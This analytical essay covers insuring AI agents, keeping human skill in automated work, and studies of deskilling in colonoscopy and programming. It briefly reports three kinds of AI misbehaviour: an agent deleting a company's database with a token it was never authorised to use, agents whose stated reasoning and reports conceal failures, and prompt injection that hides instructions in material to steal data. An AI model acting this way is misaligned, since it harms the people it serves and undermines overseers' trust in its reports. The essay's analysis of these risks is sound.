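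Cyber insurance fits AI agents poorly for a different reason. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) explains that most cyber policies are written for particular security events, such as an employee stealing data without permission. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid access token it had found in a file. An insurer might argue that nobody broke in, while the customer could reply that nobody had authorized the agent to use the token. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are revising their policy wording for cases like this.

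There is also a small market for insurance written for AI. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has backed guarantees that a model will perform as its supplier promised. Armilla began selling AI liability insurance in April 2025 and now offers limits of up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit. Testudo began underwriting in January 2026 and covers firms that use other companies' generative AI. Big "I" described its plans as excluding companies that build or modify the AI. Rosanes reports that no policy from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer replaces the cover that the standard exclusions remove.

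John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that AI insurance claims had seen "very limited claim activity to date" and spoke of the need to understand how the risks add up (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that broad AI exclusions would cause disputes because AI is becoming impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss.

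### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map this market systematically. They compared 55 AI threats, such as false statements, deepfake fraud and model drift (a decline in accuracy as the world changes), with 26 insurance products. Of these, 14 offer AI cover, six are older types of policy and six are exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairings as covered, unclear, excluded or without a public position, and discussed their disagreements.

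Most pairings (969) had no public position. Of the other 461, the coders rated 243 (52.7%) as covered, 127 as unclear and 91 as excluded. They worked mainly from insurers' public statements and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. Leung and colleagues therefore call the 52.7% an upper bound. The percentage also depends on the choice of products. More than half of the 26 exist to provide AI cover, so a high share of "covered" ratings is not surprising.

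The study probably undercounts exclusions. It rates the ISO forms as excluding only three of the 55 threats, although Leung and colleagues expect the wording to exclude more in practice. The study didn't cover signed contracts or paid claims, so the map can't predict whether an insurer will pay, but it can help a buyer decide which questions to ask.

A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, which had caused none of the recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common type of recent incident. Firms may not report a slow loss of accuracy as an incident, so drift could still be costly. But these figures are no evidence that insurers concentrate on the most common harms.

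None of the 26 products protected an insurer against one model failing for many of its customers at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new problem in the study.

### A proposal for insuring agents

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues argued that AI agents could become insurable, and that total cover for a large business could reach billions of dollars by 2030, if insurers cooperate. Trout works at AIUC, and several of his co-authors work for other insurers or brokers, so they have a commercial interest in the market they describe.

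The main difficulty in insuring AI agents is how quickly they change. Insurers usually start with low coverage limits and raise them as claims data accumulates. But the length of task that an agent can finish without help doubles about every four months, so last year's claims came from a different product. Trout and colleagues propose testing each system and using the results, along with records of how much the customer uses it, to supplement the limited claims history. The insurer would repeat the tests during the policy, because the customer may change its agents many times before renewal.

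Testing and pricing are two of the proposal's eight parts. Insurers would also pool data on incidents, model disasters that could hit many customers, support technical standards, and agree on clear policy wording. They would check an applicant's safeguards before selling cover, monitor them afterwards, and investigate each serious loss and use the findings to improve the standards. The parts depend on one another. For example, an insurer can't enforce an exclusion for failures of an outside model unless the customer keeps logs that show what failed.

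Anaesthesia offers a precedent for using insurance to encourage safer practice. American malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began to pool confidential claims, study what had gone wrong and recommend safer practice. Doctors who adopted the recommendations got premium reductions of 15–25%. Anaesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the insurers' contribution from other improvements in medicine, but it shows that premiums can fall as safety improves.

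The evidence on whether AI is becoming more insurable is mixed. Using public data, AIUC estimated that each year from 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled while use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and combine very different events. They also see the worst losses growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were filing wrongful-death suits. If the average incident became more than five times as costly over the two years, the expected loss per unit of use rose even though incidents per unit of use fell.

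### Pricing an agent from its record

Xu and colleagues propose that an insurer price each job separately, using the customer, the task and the trace, which is the record of every action the agent took. They argue that an insurer can't set the price by the model's name, because the same agent is harmless when it reads test files and dangerous when it moves a bank's money.

Their method scores each action on how far its effects could spread, how uncertain it is, when it occurs in the job and how clearly any loss would be the agent's doing. It multiplies the result by a score for irreversibility, so an action that only reads data counts as zero. The scores for the whole trace produce a chance of a claim and a likely loss. The expected payment is then

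chance of a claim × share attributable to the agent × share the insurer pays × average loss above the deductible, up to the limit

Suppose a job has a 2% chance of a $200,000 loss, 80% of it attributable to the agent. The insurer pays 90% of anything above a $10,000 deductible, up to a limit of $100,000. The expected payment is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $100,000, or $1,440. The premium also includes a charge for rare, very large losses.

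Xu and colleagues compared pricing methods on 25,000 simulated jobs. A single price for all customers of a product missed the expected claim by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 for the full method. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a job, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers would then leave, the price would rise for everyone else, and the pool would fill with the riskiest work, a process economists call adverse selection.

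The reduction in error is less impressive than it looks because Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" losses from the same traces as the prices. They used rules to calculate these losses because no insurer has a history of closed claims for AI agents. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting labels, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts. On 5,000 real coding jobs, the risk score ranked a failed job as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

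Xu and colleagues' results on prevention are more useful for deciding how much to automate. Accurate premiums did nothing to reduce the worst losses, because a premium only determines who pays. On 1,000 real coding traces, requiring a review or a restricted test whenever the expected saving exceeded its cost reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of jobs by 72%. This rule intervened in 18.8% of jobs, while a panel of AI models achieved the same protection by reviewing 51.3%. But the researchers assumed how much loss each intervention would prevent, and a real reviewer who catches few errors would prevent less.

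Better pricing did not make the simulated insurer safe either. When it charged heavily for rare large losses, its premiums covered claims and costs without outside money about 80% of the time, but fewer customers bought cover. The method also requires an agent with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of similar jobs. Xu and colleagues think this method cannot insure an unrestricted general-purpose agent, because neither the insurer nor the customer could say what the premium covers.

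### Whether an insurer's judgement can guide automation

An insurer's willingness to cover a task is useful evidence because the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. A firm that inspects AI systems for a fee usually earns the same whether or not a system later fails. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 such firms in the UK, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation body. A manager who wants an agent approved also has reasons to play down its risks, and an insurer doesn't share those reasons.

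The evidence is only as good as the insurer's inspection, though. A policy that covers AI losses because nobody thought to exclude them is no evidence about the system. Even among specialist policies, AIUC ties its cover to an audit, while Testudo, according to Big "I", promises no invasive or time-consuming audits. In one survey at Lloyd's of London, nearly half of underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that some underwriters haven't looked closely.

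A refusal is also hard to interpret. An insurer may decline because a task is dangerous or because it has no records to price the risk from. Insurers now have such records for driverless cars but not for most AI agents. Leung and colleagues found that some insurers sold cover for risks that others excluded, so they treat exclusions as commercial choices rather than findings that a risk is uninsurable. An organization that is refused cover should ask why. If data are missing, a small trial with good records may help, but a larger limit from another insurer won't make a dangerous system safer.

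Insurance can make automation more dangerous by removing the reason to pay for human review. In the claims office described earlier, a reviewer who caught 70% of the machine's errors was worth employing if each error cost the office more than $274. If an error costs $1,000, the office should employ her. But if an insurer covers errors in full, the office saves money by dismissing her. A deductible makes her worth employing again only if it is more than $274 per error, so $500 would be enough but $200 would not.

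The insurer can also reward the office for checking. At $1,000 per error, the reviewer's work reduces expected losses from $50 to $15.70 a case and costs $9.40, so a premium discount could cover her cost and leave both the insurer and the office better off. But a reviewer who catches only 15% of errors reduces expected losses by $7.35 and costs $8.30, so a discount for every office that employs a reviewer would pay for some checks that cost more than they save. To avoid this, the insurer could require a test with planted errors and base the discount on the share caught.

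Deductibles and audits don't help when the harm falls on someone the insured firm never has to compensate. Xu and colleagues note that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for customers' consequential losses. Suppose a supplier's contract caps its liability at $10,000, and its agent has a 1% chance of costing a customer $1 million. The expected harm is $10,000, but the supplier's expected liability is $100. An insurer could cover the supplier very cheaply even if the agent isn't safe. Harm to victims who never make a claim, perhaps because they don't know a program made the mistake, doesn't affect the premium.

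The law can close part of this gap by making someone pay. Trout and colleagues write that the law clarified employers' liability for injured workers in the early 1900s and made insurance compulsory. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Safer machinery contributed, but insurers had a reason to prevent injuries once each one cost them money. Insurers can't settle who should owe compensation for an AI error, because that is a question of legal responsibility.

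Money doesn't restore a life, and no contract term can change that. Insurance measures a death by the settlement amount, which depends on more than the harm. Trout and colleagues expect some wrongful-death suits against AI companies to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the companies are rich and the victims were young. An insurer might pay far less if a poorer company's system killed an older person. For steps that can kill, an organization therefore needs to decide how safe they must be before considering the cost of insurance.

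Some dangers also require a change of design before anyone considers insurance. If an agent can read private data, receives material from strangers and can send messages out, an attacker can steal the data by hiding instructions in that material. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Leung and colleagues recommend removing one of the three, and say that buying AI insurance is no substitute.

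### Who pays when one model fails for everyone

Leung and colleagues compare six arrangements for losses that hit many firms at once, and list the arrangements in the order they expect them to develop.

| Arrangement | How it helps | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider agrees to pay some claims | It covers certain disputes, such as copyright claims over outputs | Providers refuse open-ended liability |
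| Each firm keeps a second provider ready | Fewer losses depend on one model | The second model has to be able to take over |
| Firms in one industry insure one another | Members pay routine losses and buy cover for large ones | Members need similar risks |
| Insurers share losses through a reinsurance pool | No single insurer bears the whole event | It is hard to define who belongs in the pool |
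| Investors buy catastrophe bonds | They lose their money if a defined disaster occurs | Nobody has agreed how to define the disaster |
| The government pays losses above a threshold | The state can bear more than private insurers | Firms may take less care, and it needs political support |

Spreading firms over several models makes a shared fault less severe but doesn't reduce the expected loss. If the 1,000 firms in the earlier example split equally among three providers, each with its own 0.1% chance of failure, a shared fault would cost about $333 million instead of $1 billion but would be three times as likely. The standard deviation would fall from about $31 million to $18 million. This assumes that the providers fail independently, which they might not if they all trained their models on the same flawed data.

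Catastrophe bonds need a trigger that investors and insurers can observe, such as a provider's service going down for a certain number of hours. A bond with that trigger would pay nothing if the model stayed online but gave wrong answers, however large the losses.

A government may be the only body with enough money to cover the largest losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI disasters costing up to about $50 billion and almost none above that. They warn that insurers might withdraw suddenly after a disaster. When terrorism insurance collapsed after the September 11 attacks in 2001, major construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until governments intervened.

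A public guarantee agreed in advance could prevent such a collapse, but it would let firms keep the savings from automation while taxpayers covered the worst losses. Leung and colleagues rate it the most likely of the six arrangements to encourage carelessness. They say it would need deductibles, so that a firm still loses money when its systems fail, and rules to stop firms from using the guarantee without contributing to it.

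## Retained human understanding: what must be known, and by whom

When a shared model fails, an insurer or a government can pay for the losses, but an office cannot settle the next morning's claims without people who still understand the work. Understanding the work can mean knowing any of four different things, and a person can know one without the others.

| What people may understand | A question it helps them answer in a claims office | How they can lose it |
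|---|---|---|
| The case at hand | Why did this woman's payment fall by a third? | They see only the cases the software flags |
| How the automated system behaves | Which kinds of claim does the software get wrong? | The supplier updates the model |
| How to do the work without it | What should we pay, going by the documents alone? | They stop settling claims themselves |
| What the work is for | Does this rule still help the people it was meant for? | Nobody records why the rule exists |

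A caseworker who retired before the software arrived could still settle a claim by hand but couldn't predict the software's mistakes. The supplier's engineer may be able to predict those mistakes but not settle a claim. An update can make knowledge of the software out of date overnight, while manual skill fades more slowly. Knowledge of a rule's purpose can disappear unnoticed, because the software keeps applying the rule after everyone who knew the reason for it has left.

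### Hardest situations, least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that designers of industrial plants who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail.

An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching automatic controls may have become inexperienced again. He takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. He may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own corrections.

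The operator also lacks knowledge of the case at hand. People who run a plant by hand keep a mental picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge noted that they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build that picture. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm doesn't have time to do this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee AI agents have the same problem, since developers become distant from the code they have to review.

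Monitoring an automated system is harder than it seems. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks him to check those decisions, he can judge only whether the results look acceptable. He may not be able to judge even that if the company automated the work because human judgement was inadequate.

Bainbridge also worried about later generations of operators. The automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run plants by hand, but their successors would never have learned how. Staff at plants with frequent alarms at least get practice. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

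### What a team knows and its documents leave out

An organization can manage when one person forgets something if her colleagues or its files hold the same knowledge. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students who built software quickly but had stalled by the eighth week because simple changes kept breaking other parts. Nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

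Storey points out that no single developer has ever needed to understand a whole system. A team's members need enough understanding between them, and they need to know whom to ask. An organization can therefore run a system that no employee fully understands, but it can lose that ability when two people leave, even if those who stay forget nothing.

Documents replace only part of the knowledge that people take with them when they leave. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a group that wrote a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. A second group set out to extend it. They had the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice from the first group. In several major cases, the second group still proposed additions that ignored what the existing structure could already do, although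 the documents discussed this at length. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but later additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person with a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to change it. In Naur's view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep producing useful results for years, and the loss becomes apparent only when someone asks for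 a change, as a claims office might when the benefit rules change.

Naur goes too far when he says that nobody can rebuild a theory from documents alone. His cases show only that particular documents failed particular readers. Barn and Clark object that a program may have several theories and that people must be able to state them independently of the program. If so, better documents could preserve more of a theory. Naur advised a new team to discard a dead program and solve the problem from scratch, which was expensive in 1985. Code now costs so little to generate that Storey suggests having an agent rebuild a feature in a new way to help the team understand it again.

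A small experiment supports the idea that people better understand what they write themselves. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 people complete one short programming task alone and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then inserted faults into both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more faults in their own code and finished 20% faster. Only 36% said they understood their own code better than the generated code. Both programs were short, so the difference could be larger or smaller in a system of 200,000 lines.

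### The argument for keeping some of the work

These observations suggest an argument against automating everything:

1. Automation sometimes fails in conditions outside those in which anyone tested it.
2. When it does, a person must notice and take over.
3. Noticing and taking over require knowledge that people gain only by doing the work.
4. So some of the work must stay with people.

The first premise is hard to dispute for systems that deal with an open-ended world. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list, let alone test, everything an agent might do. The premise is much weaker for a closed task such as addition, where the same rules apply to every number.

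The second premise has more exceptions. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping the system is simple and cheap. Some failures, such as those in certain nuclear reactors, develop within seconds, too fast for any person to respond. Bainbridge says these need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

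A second system could also take over. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026) found that some developers who couldn't understand generated code gave the bugs back to a coding agent, then relied on tests to confirm that everything still worked. But an agent that repairs its own code is hardly independent, and may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug. A separately built system is a better safeguard if something can detect the failure and decide which system to trust. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, accept that an organization with a good enough second check may need little or no human reserve.

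The word "only" in the third premise is too strong, because people can also learn on simulators. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, though operators needed an accurate one to learn fast reactions. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. The main limit is that simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training for such faults has to teach general ways of investigating.

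US nuclear rules require both live work and rehearsal. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Operators also rehearse specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. A claims office could do something similar by giving staff old claims with the outcomes hidden, which would provide feedback sooner than most real claims do. The argument therefore supports regular practice, but not all of it has to be live work.

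### What it costs to keep a skill

Even if all three premises hold, keeping a skill may cost more than the rare failure it guards against. Suppose the claims office from earlier handles 100,000 claims a year. Its software makes errors in 5% of cases, and its reviewers catch 70% of them. To stay in practice, staff settle 5% of the claims by hand. If each error costs $1,000, the manual work adds about $170,000 a year in costs, mostly wages. If there is a 2% chance each year that the software fails badly enough for staff to take over, that work must save $8.5 million per failure to be worth its cost.

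Practice may also make people better reviewers on ordinary days. If it kept the share of errors they catch from falling from 70% to 66%, it would be justified even if the software never failed. This benefit shrinks as the software improves. Software that errs in 0.5% of cases leaves a tenth as many errors to catch, so practice would have to prevent a fall at least ten times as large to be justified on this basis. At that error rate, the rare failure is almost the only reason left to practice.

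Gan and Gan found the same pattern when they simulated an organization that plans ahead and bears all the losses from its errors. They gave the organization automated checkers of different quality and calculated how much practice it would choose to keep.

| | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Routine work kept for practice | All | None |
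| Errors caught when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors missed over the long run, failures included | 15.0% | 8.8% |

These figures depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting. Under those assumptions, the organization with the better checker misses fewer errors over the long run, so it isn't being careless. But it does much worse while the checker is down, and the calculation assumes that errors are no more common during an outage. A software update that both disabled the checker and introduced new errors would break that assumption.

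An organization whose errors can kill may therefore prefer to set a minimum standard rather than minimize its average cost. In the simulation, requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors during any failure raised costs by about 15% for the organization with the best checker. The other organizations already kept enough skill to meet the requirement, so their costs did not rise.

Training people after the failure begins would come too late for the first decisions. If staff keep a share *q* of their capability from one month to the next, and new training first helps in month *L* after the failure, the capability they need at the start is

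minimum capability / *q*^(*L* − 1)

If they lose 10% of their skill a month and training takes effect after four months, they need to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times the minimum. They could start lower if working without the software restored their skill, or if trained help arrived sooner.

### Calculators, compilers and autopilots

Most people can safely forget how to do long division, because a pocket calculator follows fixed rules and a calculator of a different model can check its answer in seconds. Storey describes handing a small, separate task to a tool, such as a spell-checker, as rational. The person still has to know which sum to do and roughly what the answer should be. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0, the calculator will do the arithmetic correctly and return an overdose, which she is more likely to notice if she knows what a normal dose is.

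Compilers are harder to understand than calculators, yet most programmers use them without being able to write the machine instructions. This is reasonable because the programming language has precise rules, many users expose faults in the compiler, and a programmer can often try another one. A few specialists still need to understand how compilers work, as Naur's example shows, and other programmers now rely on them for knowledge that every programmer once had.

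An English request is much less precise than a program, although some people expect AI-written code to follow the same path, with the request replacing the program. Storey notes that today's AI accepts vague requests, fills in the gaps and produces plausible results that may miss what the user intended. Programmers can give up knowledge of the machine instructions more safely than knowledge of what the program is supposed to do.

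The argument for retaining human skill applies better to autopilots. They can encounter conditions that their designers didn't test, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. A second autopilot can take over after many faults, but both may fail together if they rely on the same broken sensor. Pilots therefore need to be able to fly without an autopilot. People need to retain this kind of skill for safety when a system can fail in unexpected conditions, stopping is dangerous, and no independent system can take over in time.

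Automation can also help people understand the case at hand. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using autopilot reported planning more deeply in emergencies with the aircraft itself, perhaps because the autopilot held it steady and gave them time to think. They reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them.

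### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis is the opposite case. Lean has checked all 17 million lines of the proof, but no one has read them through. Levent Alpöge released no accompanying paper, and a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026).

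The safety argument is no reason to reject such a proof, because a proof can't stop working when conditions change and nobody will have to take over from it in an emergency. Mathematicians want to understand it because understanding is much of the reason they do mathematics. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) quotes William Thurston, who measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people understand and think more clearly about mathematics.

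De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should be something mathematicians can grasp and share. A reader can then check it herself instead of taking someone's word. This is a good reason to want a better proof, but "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians now know the hypothesis is true and can use it in other work, though they still lack the ideas that might help them solve different problems.

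In an earlier project, computer checking made people more certain of a proof they already understood, whereas the Riemann proof gave them certainty without understanding. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved decades before. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician funded to do the same work said they learned nothing about mathematics from it.

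Understanding a proof can also be useful later. Tao argues that many applications become possible only after mathematicians have digested a theory and worked it into standard textbooks. This can take years, but people can rely on the theorem in the meantime.

Workers can also value skill for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control. An employer may have good reasons to preserve satisfying work, but should call it a safety measure only if doing the work helps people catch errors or take over from the automation.

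### Explanations and understanding

Retained understanding still matters when an AI system can explain a claim, a program or a proof within seconds, because the explanation may be false. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures.

A true explanation can also leave the reader with little understanding. Naur's second group had accurate documents and still missed how the compiler worked. Tao argues that AI can make a proof too smooth by presenting the hard steps as if they were routine. Human authors often leave an apologetic remark or an unusually careful passage where they struggled, so readers know where to slow down. Bainbridge wondered whether operators might similarly learn less from a very clear display, because they would not have to think about the information.

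Storey warns that teams who use AI to document AI-written code may only appear to understand it. The documents also make any lack of understanding harder to detect, because a manager who asks whether the team has explained its system will find that it has.

Ryle's idea of a theory suggests that a better test is to ask people questions that the explanation doesn't answer. A claims office could change one fact in a case, such as the date a woman moved in with her son, and ask a caseworker what the new payment should be and why, before showing the software's answer. An AI explanation may help the caseworker learn to do this, especially if she works through it and then tries new cases without it. For software, Storey suggests a sign that managers can look for in ordinary work: a developer makes a change expecting one result and gets another.

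## Evidence on whether people keep their skills

The case for regular practice assumes that skilled people get worse when AI does their work and that beginners who rely on AI never become skilled. "Deskilling" can mean either. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a paper on medical training, uses the word only for the loss of a skill and calls the failure to acquire one "never-skilling".

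Researchers detect a loss of skill by comparing people with their own past performance, and a failure to learn by comparing beginners who used AI with similar beginners who didn't. The difference also matters to employers, because someone who has lost a skill may recover it with a little practice, while someone who never had it needs the full training.

### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

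Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

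Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, worries most that the two groups of patients differed. The later group is known to have included more men, who have more adenomas, which makes the fall more striking. But it is unclear whether everyone in that group was randomly assigned to it. If doctors had chosen AI-assisted colonoscopy for patients who seemed likely to have growths, they would have found fewer growths in the rest even if their skill had not declined. Sánchez adds that the season or a longer trend could have contributed. A comparison with centres that had no AI in the same months would have helped to rule this out.

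The study also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search. Doctors who had grown used to the software may have started to hurry. Hurrying would still be an effect of AI, but a change of habit is easier to reverse than a loss of ability. Zhou mentions another possible mechanism, citing an earlier study which found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on.

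The detection rate counts an examination with one tiny adenoma the same as one with a large, dangerous growth. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. There were too few of these growths to rule out harm, but the results give no sign that doctors missed more of them.

Even if the fall was real, a clinic could still find adenomas in more patients overall by using AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Suppose AI raises a clinic's rate by eight points when doctors use it, but the rate falls by six points when they don't. The clinic then has a net gain if it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations. However, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may overstate AI's benefit, because some doctors in the comparison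 groups might already have become worse at unaided detection after using AI.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

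| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors comes from a change in who did the examinations. Three doctors with below-average rates did 299 of them in the first phase but only 56 in the last.

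This result is less reassuring than it seems. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors had been learning for well over a year by the last phase, so their rate could have stayed flat because ordinary practice made up for a loss of skill. The software also gave the experienced doctors no measurable help, and if they paid it little attention, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

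Pedersen and colleagues offer another reason for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a clinic that gives up AI more than one that uses it every day and must work without it when it suddenly fails.

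*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, examined longer use of AI at a Japanese hospital. It analysed 4,712 patients over three years, half examined in rooms with AI and half in rooms without it. The study tracked doctors who started with high detection rates and those who started with low rates, using a running total of successes and failures whose slope shows whether performance is improving. In examinations without AI, the first group improved and the second showed no significant change. The study had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have improved even more without it. It also covered only one hospital.

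Henry and East (2026) also point out, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, that doctors in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured. There are too few cancers to settle the matter. If Henry and East are right, a clinic that tracked only the adenoma detection rate would see an improvement while its doctors missed more cancers.

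### Beginners who learn with AI

The evidence on trainee doctors is more encouraging, though very thin. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compares three doctors who trained with AI and three who trained without it. In their first 1,000 independent examinations each, all done without AI, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. Frequent alerts during training may have taught the AI-trained doctors to search more slowly. However, with only three doctors in each group, one unusually good AI-trained doctor could account for much of the gap, and the researchers did not assign the training at random.

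In a randomised trial, programmers who could use AI while learning a new library scored lower on a later quiz than those who could not. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied developers learning Trio, a programming library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them knew. According to Anthropic, which published the work, the 52 participants were mostly junior and had 35 minutes to write two features. Half could use an AI assistant that would produce the correct code on request. All then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Anthropic describes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The AI group was about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

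The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. People who wrote the code by hand made more mistakes and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. The result goes against Anthropic's interest in selling coding assistants, so commercial bias is less of a worry than usual. But the quiz came straight after the task, and one session can't show how a year of such work would affect people's skills.

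People in the AI group learned very different amounts. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. Two people generated code and then questioned the assistant about it, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own methods, so the better learners may just have been more curious.

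### Skill and effort

Unaided performance can also fall because people stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants worked through a series of problems with the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without it. The AI group then lost access without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

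| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no earlier AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment they tested everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance.

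In both fraction experiments, about half of the gap came from extra skipped problems and the rest from extra wrong answers. Participants earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, so the experiments measured willingness as well as ability. People might try harder in paid work with real consequences. A reviewer who gives up is no more useful than one who doesn't know how to check, but better incentives may help only the reviewer who gives up.

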